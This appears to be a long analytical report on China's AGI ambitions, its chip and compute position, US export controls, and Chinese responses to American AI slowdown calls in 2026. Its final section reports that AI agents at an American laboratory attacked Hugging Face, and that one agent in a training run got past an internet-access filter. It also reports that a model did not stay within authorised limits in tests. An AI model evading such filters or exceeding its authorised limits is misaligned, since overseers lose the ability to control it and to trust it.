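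The founders of the leading companies are much plainer about what they want. ChinaTalk quotes Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek as saying "Our destination is AGI" and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot as saying that AGI is the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. He also has a commercial reason to pursue AGI. He estimates that wages make up half of the world's output, so an AI that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry. But Robin Li of Baidu has said that the best AI is still far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there.

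People who need investors have a reason to talk like this, but Liang has also put up his own money. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that he repeatedly told investors he was committed to AGI before DeepSeek's first outside funding round, in June 2026. He invested about $3 billion himself and made investors keep their stakes for five years, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. Those terms make little sense for a founder who wants a quick profit, so they are a fairly credible sign that his commitment is sincere.

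The same round made the state a part-owner of DeepSeek, at first with a small stake. A government-backed AI fund, which had at one point considered leading the round, put in about $150 million. Investors valued the company at more than $50 billion, so that would have bought roughly 0.3% of it. The fund was the only outside investor to get voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined a second round of nearly $16 billion in October.

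The state is helping to pay for DeepSeek, whose founder openly wants AGI, but that doesn't prove the state wants AGI too. DeepSeek has helped Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers make their products better at running powerful models, and a government intent on self-sufficiency would value that even if it didn't care about AGI. The government may also want a vote in a company that has become famous.

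### What the believer and the sceptic disagree about

In early 2025 ChinaTalk staged a debate between a believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a sceptic. Much of their disagreement is over what the Politburo meant in spring 2023 when it called for the development of 通用人工智能, the standard Chinese term for AGI, which can also mean "general-purpose AI". The believer argues that the leaders must have had human-level AI in mind, since everyone was talking about it at the time. The sceptic replies that the People's Daily, the party's newspaper, explained the phrase a couple of months later as AI that can do many tasks instead of one. When the industry ministry then offered money for "AGI", it described projects aimed at data centres with just 1,024 chips, and the same funding round covered the metaverse.

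Under the looser meaning, an ordinary chatbot already counts as 通用人工智能. This matters a great deal for the documents Johnson cites, because he usually translates the phrase as AGI. One of his examples is a contest for general AI applications in Inner Mongolia that drew more than 120 companies, which can't all have been trying to match the human mind. But some Chinese scientists do use the phrase in its full sense. The institute in Beijing, for example, was set up to build agents with a person's core cognitive abilities.

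Both camps also cite the AI+ plan and agree on what it contains. Johnson points to its call for scientific foundation models and new ways of doing research, which might well need stronger models than China has. Chen and Rithmire point to what it says about factories. Reading the plan more closely won't settle which part Beijing cares about most.

The believer and the sceptic also disagree about facts. The sceptic says that no Chinese investor was willing to invest heavily in AGI and that China's AI chips were scattered across small, underused clusters. The believer blames American export controls for the scattered chips and thinks Chinese companies would build giant clusters if they could. ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic won the debate, but warned that this could change if the government or major investors began "radically centralizing resources" while changing their public tone. The sceptic's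 point about investors is already out of date. In early 2025, no big Chinese AI start-up except DeepSeek, whose value was unknown, was worth more than $3.3 billion.

### Testing both readings on the same observations

| | If Beijing is following | If Beijing is racing |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | State money goes to factories, robots and services | State money goes to the largest training runs |
| Chips and talent | Competing companies keep their own | The state pools them in one or two projects |
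| Official vocabulary | Productivity and practical uses | AGI as a national goal, perhaps with a date |
| The best models | Companies give them away to win users | The state keeps them from foreigners |

Chinese companies have begun to spend more like racers. OhmyNews reports that ByteDance arranged a $29.6 billion loan to help raise its capital spending to as much as $70 billion, and that Tencent's capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 was 176% higher than a year earlier. By Kyle Chan's count, the four largest American spenders still planned about $650 billion for the year. Much of the Chinese hardware must also go to serving customers, since daily traffic on ByteDance's Doubao chatbot almost tripled in the first half of 2026. The known state money still goes largely to industry, robots and chips. The fast-follower reading therefore predicted the state's spending well, but was less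 accurate about company spending.

Chan thinks China has something like a Manhattan Project for making chips. The government knows how to mobilise an industry, but so far it has done so for hardware and not for models. Graylin adds that the state has pushed some leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. Companies also need official approval to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Both policies make little sense if the government expects AGI in two years, but they might make sense if it is preparing for a long contest.

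Beijing has extended travel curbs to leading AI staff at private companies, according to a headline in The Straits Times. The curbs keep researchers in China but leave them working for firms that compete with each other. Beijing's actions on chips and talent together look more like those of a fast follower, though they would also fit a race that Beijing expects to be long.

Official language is harder to interpret. Neither Xi nor the State Council has set a date for AGI, which is what the fast-follower reading predicted. But the language of competition is strong. Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the People's Daily in February 2025 that AI was moving from "weak" to "strong" and was a "strategic commanding height" in the rivalry between great powers. Around the same time, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China would not engage in "unrestrained international competition".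 A government could say both things whether it was racing or following, so the lack of a date is more useful evidence.

The predictions of those who think Beijing is racing held up best on exports. News emerged in July 2026 that the Ministry of Commerce had been asking companies about cutting off foreign access to their models. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on unnamed sources, says the talks covered unreleased models. Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. A year earlier, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke had written that the government's support for open source was unlikely to wane soon. Johnson had predicted that the party would shape how Chinese AI is exported.

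On 16 October, the ministry formally proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's export-control list, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Companies would need a licence to export the core technology of the most powerful models, including their weights. The proposal is milder than the July talks suggested. Foreigners could still use the models through apps and websites, and exports involving open-source AI would go through simpler procedures, such as automatic licences. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) gives 15 November as the deadline for comments. While the list remains a draft, exporters already have to register with the ministry.

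According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the licences would cover any model that passed at least one of three thresholds: 10²⁶ calculations in training, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use. No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the training threshold. Chinese regulators are therefore preparing for larger models than their companies have released, which suggests they expect the companies to keep scaling up.

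The controls aren't necessarily evidence of racing, though, since a follower with models worth stealing would guard them too. Beijing also had a recent American example to copy. In June Washington had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models, although it later lifted the ban for one of them. The ministry also cited safety, saying the controls would prevent misuse and help keep AI under human control. Still, the view that China is a fast follower relied heavily on China giving its best models away, and anyone who holds it now has to allow for a state that wants to decide which models are given away.

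### From "not racing" to "would reciprocate"

If the Chinese state aims to follow close behind rather than race to AGI, a Western pause would be less risky, but the West still could not count on China to pause too.

A government that doesn't believe in AGI sees nothing to restrain. According to OhmyNews, Z.ai founder Tang Jie thinks the safety problems people discuss before a model reaches real AGI may still be low-level ones. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report, says that for some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories, the AI apocalypse "feels like a first-world problem". Officials who agreed with these engineers might happily sign a ban on superintelligence, because they would expect to give up nothing by signing. They would be much less willing to cap the general-purpose models that AI+ depends on. If they later came to believe in superintelligence,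 they would see that the ban required them to give up a great deal, and they might regret having signed it.

Companies may also race without the state. Z.ai raised $5 billion in September 2026, just as Amodei and others in America were calling for a slower pace. It planned to spend the money on its next base model, computing power and a system that learns entirely by itself. The OhmyNews columnist says Chinese companies speed up AI development while the state slows it down. If that is right, an American pause would change little in China unless officials used their considerable power over the laboratories to slow them down, and officials who think AGI is far away have no reason to do so.

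Finally, a follower may start to race once it thinks AGI is near. Following makes sense while chips are scarce, the leader shows what works and coming second does little harm. Chinese leaders would see more harm in coming second if they came to believe that the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage. A Western pause could even force the decision on them. Once China caught up, it would have to choose whether to stop or go ahead, and its behavior as a follower would be weak evidence of which it would choose. This is the most serious of the three problems, because it would appear only after the West had given up part of its lead.

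### Signs of a turn since Claude Mythos

Some of the conditions for such a change appeared in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which attracted wide attention that spring, is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use it against China. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, said China needed its own Mythos. His company sells security to the government, so he has a commercial interest in saying so, but calls for a Chinese equivalent of a dangerous American model are still a bad sign for reciprocity. China might have a reason to stop if it feared AI in anyone's hands, but fear of AI in American hands is a reason to catch up.

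Chinese developers have also become more interested in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) described them as trying to close the gap with Anthropic. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November Z.ai wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and Tencent's chief AI scientist had called self-improvement "a very plain idea". These aims seem to conflict with the earlier reports that Chinese companies think rapid self-improvement is a long way off, but the companies may be working on a more modest form of it in the meantime.

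The blogger has the impression that Chinese companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence far beyond it. If he is right, that is a problem for anyone hoping for restraint, because a company can badly want human-level AI without fearing superintelligence.

The party's own publications have gone further on the danger. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the theory journal that had printed Xi's remarks on runaway technology in June, warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies China's AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers think the journal was speaking only for itself, and the article did not call for slowing down. Still,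 it makes it harder to argue that nobody near the leadership takes superintelligence seriously. But leaders who took it seriously might want either to limit it or to build it before the Americans, and the article is compatible with both.

In 2025 ChinaTalk described a change that would count as evidence of racing, and only part of it has happened. The public tone is different, and state-backed investors have put more money into a leading laboratory. But there is still no sign that Beijing is pooling the country's chips or its best researchers in a single project, and it still makes companies ask permission to buy American chips. Approving large purchases of Nvidia's chips for one or two favoured laboratories would be a much clearer sign of racing than anything in *Qiushi*.

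## Computing power, and whether China could overtake a West that paused

If the Chinese government decided to race, it would be limited by its supply of chips, which American export controls keep scarce. Since 2022, about seven times as much AI computing power has gone to the United States as to China. Yet the best Chinese models are only about four to seven months behind on the main public measures. If the West halted completely for about a year, China could probably catch up in that time, and perhaps much sooner. Pulling ahead would be harder, because Chinese laboratories would then have to find out for themselves what works.

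### How the controls bind

An AI chip has two main parts. A logic die does the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips, supplies data fast enough to keep the die working. The United States restricts China's access to finished chips, HBM and the machines that make logic dies. Since November 2026 it has also restricted the renting of chips in other countries.

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can't buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. It instead prints each layer in several passes on older machines, which costs more and spoils more chips. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates that SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half the density of the Taiwanese process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips. A laboratory in Shenzhen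 has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but Kyle Chan (2026) told the House committee in April that commercial use was probably years away.

Memory is the tighter constraint for now. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American controls on them took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. It thinks Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, only about 240,000 of them with Chinese HBM. Half will use a slower kind of memory, which makes them better suited to processing a user's prompt than to generating the answer. Most of the others will depend on stockpiled or smuggled stacks.

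Washington has mostly tightened the controls over the years, but it loosened them considerably at the start of 2026:

- **October 2022.** The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them.
- **October 2023.** BIS tightened and widened the rules. BIS described the target as chips "critical for military advantage".
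- **December 2024.** BIS added HBM, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024) explains.
- **April 2025.** Washington required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It relented in July, but Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the chip, according to IFP, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.
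- **January 2026.** BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way to sales of the much stronger H200, which officials had until then presumed they would refuse. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive.
- **16 November 2026.** BIS released its rule on remote access to chips.

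Before the November rule, a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia that it was forbidden to buy. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Now a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give companies with Chinese parents more than a set amount of computing power. The rule can also apply to chips already installed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's calculation that the limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, so any serious training run would need a licence.

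The rule also covers models that someone else trains on such chips and supplies to a Chinese company, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out. Exporters now need licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American and reports what it receives.

None of this has had time to change much. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. The rule may also be open to challenge in court. BIS had earlier asked Congress for a law giving it power over remote access, which WilmerHale reads as a sign that the agency thought it lacked that power. Enforcement depends on data-centre operators in other countries finding out who ultimately owns their customers.

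### What each side has

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate where the world's AI chips are. It measures them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip first shipped in 2022) with the same rated computing power. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection of spending by five American and four Chinese technology companies.

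| | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI compute supplied since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | Epoch AI |
| AI compute produced in 2026, in H100-equivalents | 23 million (Nvidia) | 880,000 (Huawei) | Epoch AI |
| Peak speed of a current flagship chip, in petaflops | 13.5 (Nvidia B300) | 2 (Huawei Ascend 950) | Epoch AI |
| Capital spending by the largest companies in 2026 | $764 billion | $102 billion | Heffernan |
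| Private investment in AI in 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | Heffernan |

Some of these rows overstate the American lead. Nvidia sells to the whole world, so its output is not all American compute, and Huawei is only one of several Chinese chipmakers. The private investment figures leave out much Chinese government funding for industry. But all five rows show the United States ahead, and the gap in hardware has been growing. The American share of new AI compute was 60% to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI figures in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* (2026), an investment newsletter.

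Epoch AI doesn't expect Huawei to close the gap with Nvidia this decade. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, while Nvidia could be making nearly 100 million in 2028. These are one organisation's forecasts about a secretive industry, but the gap is wide enough that Huawei would still be behind even if they were off by a lot.

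China's total compute is harder to estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried two methods. One analyst counted the chips China could have bought, made, smuggled or rented, while another worked backwards from what its companies would need to train and run their models. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk found the agreement encouraging but claims only that the figure is right to within a factor of ten.

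Chinese companies still get many Nvidia chips, although Nvidia's chief executive said in May 2026 that the company's share of the Chinese market was zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026). The market research firm IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia AI chips shipped in China in the first half of that year, more than Huawei's 572,000. The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026) notes that IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it had counted, or whether they included smuggled ones.

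### Ways round the controls

Renting compute abroad may have been China's most important way around US chip export controls. Nobody outside the industry knows how much it rents, because cloud companies don't publish the figure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, written in May 2026, points out that Chinese customers could then rent unlimited compute, even on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are far more powerful than any Washington lets China buy. One known provider is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that serves Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in South-East Asia. American officials also suspect it of diverting chips to China, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026).

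Smuggling is easier to estimate because there is evidence both where the chips are diverted and where they are sold. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) made one estimate from indictments and news reports about diverted chips, and a second from the number of dealers in China and how much they sell. Its combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute. The range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what fraction of the smuggling is detected. In the biggest case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips to a front company. Trade statistics also look suspicious, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of these exports.

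Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting many of them. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips so that each can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei already sells one that links 384, and it plans to ship one with 8,192 before the end of the year. Epoch AI considers this the area where Huawei is most competitive. But Huawei can't give every pair of chips in a system that large a full-speed connection. Data sent between distant chips has to cross shared links that can become congested, so the software must keep most traffic between nearby chips. Huawei's software is still far less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they still couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest,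 Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Chinese developers also try to get more out of each chip. Chan describes DeepSeek's "sparse attention", which means a model doesn't have to compare every word of a long text with every other, and quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer digits. He thinks such methods partly explain how Chinese laboratories have stayed so close to American ones. Astral Codex Ten doubts that Chinese models are any more efficient than American ones and blames most claims to the contrary on bad accounting of chips. Both views can be true if efficiency methods spread quickly. A method that DeepSeek publishes helps Chinese laboratories do more with their chips, but American laboratories read the same papers and can apply it to far more chips.

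### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI (2026) combines many benchmarks into one index of model capability. It found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. The index compares open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, but most leading open-weight models now come from China.

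Britain's AI Security Institute measured hacking ability separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. This series therefore shows the lag shrinking, while the other shows it growing slightly. Each series depends on a handful of models, so a single strong release can move the lag by a month or two.

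Stanford University's 2026 AI Index uses Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the top American model scored 1,503 points and the top Chinese one 1,464, according to Heffernan, who reports that the Index describes this as a gap of about 2.7%. That percentage means very little because Arena scores, like chess ratings, have no natural zero. A 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Thirteen months earlier DeepSeek's R1 had trailed by only 5 points, a nearly even split, so the American lead grew on this measure too. But Arena voters mostly ask everyday questions, and two models can do equally well on those while differing greatly at research or hacking.

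The true gap may be wider than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public and private benchmarks. Both showed the same trend, but the public benchmarks understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, or accidentally train it on the answers, but they can't study a private test's questions in advance. American companies also restrict access to some of their strongest systems, so a comparison of publicly available models can miss the American frontier.

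A joint British and American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 supports the view that the gap is wider on hard tasks. K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws and could not complete the most difficult levels, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Some errors make China look further behind than it is. A comparison of open-weight models leaves out China's closed ones, including the ByteDance model that led the Chinese entries on Arena. Testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may serve a worse version. China's laboratories have unreleased models too. A lag of four months is therefore a reasonable low estimate, and eight months would not be surprising.

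### How much of China's pace comes from America

A lag this short is surprising for a country with so few chips. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute should give a lead of one to two years. The Institute for Progress reached a similar figure using a different method. According to Heffernan's account of its analysis, an American advantage of about 16 times in training compute would give a lead of 13 months if Chinese laboratories could not use distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. Distillation lets them recover about half of that lead, leaving about six and a half months.

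American laboratories say much of this learning breaks their rules. Anthropic published a report on large-scale distillation campaigns that it attributed to several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented similar campaigns. Chan told Congress that the operators spread their requests across networks of accounts to hide where the requests came from. Moonshot is also accused of training partly on restricted American chips in countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded.

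Outsiders can't easily settle this. The American companies hold the records of who used their models, and they have a commercial interest in portraying their competitors as copyists. The embassy would presumably have denied the charges whether or not they were true. The companies have made the same complaint independently, which is some evidence for it, and distillation is cheap and hard to stop, so it would be strange if nobody did it. But Chan, who wants Washington to prevent distillation, says it can improve a model only so far and doesn't fully explain Chinese progress. American researchers recognise the innovations in Chinese papers as real.

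Distillation also seems to work better for some abilities than others. If a model refuses to write working attacks, a distiller has very few to copy, which may be one reason K3 did poorly on them.

If the leader stopped, Chinese laboratories would also lose the other benefits of following it, such as proven methods. When a company releases a model that can do something no earlier model could, rivals learn that the goal is reachable and roughly how much effort it is worth, even if the company keeps its methods secret. This matters most to a laboratory short of chips, because a failed experiment uses a larger share of its computing power.

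The dependence is partly mutual, because China's laboratories publish a great deal that Americans can use. But the United States is ahead, so it depends on China much less than China depends on it. Nobody has measured how much of China's pace depends on the United States, though that determines how long a Western pause could safely last.

### Catching up and passing

Suppose every Western laboratory stops improving its models on the same day, when China is four months behind. The time China needs to catch up is its lag divided by its pace, where a pace of 1 is the frontier's speed before the pause. If the lag is actually eight months, China would need twice as long at any given pace.

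| China's pace after the halt | What would have to be true | From 4 months behind | From 8 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the frontier's former pace | Existing American models and papers are all that China needs | 4 months | 8 months |
| Half | New American models supplied half of China's speed, or chips become much scarcer | 8 months | 16 months |
| One-third | China loses its leader and much of its rented compute together | 12 months | 24 months |

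The fastest case is quite plausible. If the lag has stayed roughly constant, China has been moving at about the frontier's pace and would only have to continue. A pause also would not immediately end the help China gets from America. Chinese developers could still distil the models that American companies had released, unless those companies withdrew them, and would spend these months building things that others had already shown to be possible.

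The slower cases become more likely the longer the halt lasts. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation halves China's lag. This measures how far behind China is, not how fast it advances, but it suggests that losing access to new models could slow China considerably. The November rule on remote access could reduce its compute at the same time. A pace of one-third would require both losses to be severe, and there is no evidence yet that they would be.

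Most proposals, including Amodei's, are for a slower pace rather than a halt, which would let the West keep its lead for longer. If Western laboratories moved at half their former speed and China continued at full speed, a four-month lead would last eight months. If China slowed to three-quarters speed, the lead would last 16 months. If China also slowed to half speed, because its progress had depended on the West's, the gap would never close.

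It would be reasonable to expect Chinese laboratories to slow down once they reached the frontier where the West had paused, even if they had closed the gap quickly. They would no longer have a stronger model to distil or a competitor's success to copy. To go further, they would have to try several directions and spend computing power on those that failed, and a shortage of chips hinders this kind of work most.

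Chinese developers would still have enough hardware to continue if the West paused. A sevenfold American advantage in computing power matters while both sides are training new models, but once the leader stops, the follower needs only enough to train the next one. China's proposed export controls set a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations for a training run, which no released Chinese model had reached by late October. An H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so 50,000 of them running at 40% of that speed would finish such a run in two months. That is less than 2% of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total. China's compute is divided among many companies and busy serving customers, so no single laboratory can easily assemble that much today, but the government could assemble it for them if it badly wanted the next model.

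If the West paused and then saw China catching up, it could resume training. It would be in a stronger position to do so if it had kept buying chips during the pause. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide grows about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI, and most of it goes to the United States. After a year's pause, American laboratories could have more than twice the compute they began with. That would be a safeguard against being overtaken, but Chinese officials who saw the United States accumulating chips might doubt that it had paused at all.

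The safeguard works only if the West can tell how close China is. At present it can, because Chinese companies release their model weights and anyone can test the models. If the Ministry of Commerce's licences for exporting model weights led companies to stop releasing their best models abroad, Western governments would know much less about China's lag when they most needed to know it. Any plan for a long pause would need another way to measure the lag.

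So China could exploit a long and complete halt, as the sceptics say, but a short halt or a moderate slowdown would reduce the West's lead only slightly, as the optimists say. People who argue about "a pause" without giving its length or depth are often talking about different proposals. Ordinary safety rules would hardly affect the lead. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the rules under discussion in America would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training, which would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power to about 9.8 times.

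### What the controls do to the case for reciprocity

Export controls make it easier for the West to pause. Without them China would have more chips, its lag would probably be shorter, and it would have a better chance of passing a West that had stopped. The controls also reduce what Beijing could gain by defecting, which is one of the premises of the case for reciprocity. People who want to slow AI down therefore often support them. Some opponents of safety rules warn that China will win but also want to sell it chips, which is a little odd. According to an Institute for Progress calculation cited by Astral Codex Ten, America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling and 10 times as much with it. Allowing China to buy a slightly reduced Blackwell chip would have cut America's lead to about twice as much.

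The advantage may not last, and the controls may be shortening it. Chan argues that the controls slow Chinese AI in the near term but have pushed Beijing into an all-out effort to make its own chips. Before 2023 Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips, and by 2025 Chinese makers had 41%. Astral Codex Ten replies that China was always going to build its own industry and would use American chips as well if it could get them. China planned to lead in semiconductors as early as 2014, which supports the reply, but Chan seems right that the controls made those plans much more urgent. On either view, a pause is safer for the West in the 2020s than in the 2030s.

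The export controls also make it harder for Chinese leaders to believe in Western restraint. In 2023 BIS talked mainly about military advantage. A year later its rules were "aimed at delaying China's development of advanced AI", in the words of the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, and at holding back China's chip industry. After four years of trying to slow Chinese AI, the US government will find it hard to persuade Beijing that a joint slowdown is about safety. Chinese negotiators will probably ask for chips in return for any limit, and American negotiators would then be trading away the lead in computing power that lets the US slow down without being overtaken.

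Finally, the chip controls make it harder to infer China's intentions from what its laboratories do. If no Chinese laboratory trains a model beyond the American frontier in the next two years, the government might be content to follow, or it might be desperate to lead but unable to get the chips. The outcome should hardly change anyone's estimate of which explanation is right.

The clearest evidence of what China wants comes from choices that the export controls leave open, such as whether Beijing pools its chips in one project. Lifting the controls would be a far better test, but if it showed that China wants to race, the West would already have given up its lead.

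It will soon be harder to tell Chinese restraint from a shortage of chips. From February 2027, some Chinese laboratories may lose much of the compute they rent abroad. If their new models then arrive more slowly, people who hope for reciprocity will be tempted to see caution in Beijing, although the simplest explanation will be the lost compute.

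## How China responded to the American pauses and calls to slow down in 2026

The new limits on rented chips will not constrain Chinese laboratories until February 2027, so they can't explain what those laboratories did in the second half of 2026. Between July and November, American companies paused some of their training, and the heads of three of them called for slower progress. This was the closest thing so far to a direct test of reciprocity, and China did not visibly slow down in return. But it was a poor test, because the companies held back only in part, mostly for a few weeks, and nobody in Washington offered Beijing a deal.

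### What the American companies held back

The first appeal came on 28 July, when staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading laboratories published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", shortly after news broke that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The letter asked for "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", that is, the means to slow down later. Hajdari counted more than 1,100 signatures, and *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) put the number at nearly 1,400 by mid-September.

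By contrast, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats in a cable dated 16 July to promote American AI as the best available and to describe attempts to build rival systems from scratch as a waste of time and resources, according to a Reuters report that Hajdari cites.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, the part that prepares models for release, for two weeks, Axios reported. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

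Both companies kept releasing models. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, its strongest system, on 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold on its largest run. A Chinese planner would have seen the American frontier advance sharply that month.

Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic's only unilateral step was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Amodei wanted democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", and acknowledged that global pacing would require cooperation with China. He also warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. He asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling, remote access and distillation.

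Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the call within a day or so. Amodei told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" was what would happen if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

OpenAI's broadest pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards, the Press Trust of India reported. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. OpenAI made these sacrifices because its own agents had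 misbehaved, and it did not ask any Chinese company to do the same.

### What Chinese officials said

Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to the essay on 14 September. He said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, as translated in The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that he also called on all parties to promote "the open and inclusive development of AI".

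Singer, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, took Guo's reply as a rejection of slowing down. That fits its tone but goes a little beyond what Guo said. In the remarks that Xinhua and others quote, Guo neither refused to slow down nor showed any interest in doing so. According to Mint, the question combined the calls for a slowdown with the claim that a Chinese advantage would be a grave danger, and "fearmongering" fits that claim better than it fits the calls. Singer thinks the reply probably reflects geopolitics rather than a permanent stance, and that Beijing may change its position as Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

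President Trump had already rejected the proposed slowdown when Guo responded to it. On Sunday Trump had said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". On Monday, in a call with Nvidia's chief executive, he called the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax" and said that critics were playing into the hands of people who did not want AI to happen, who "could also be China". Meanwhile, Chinese state media were describing the slowdown as a plot against China.

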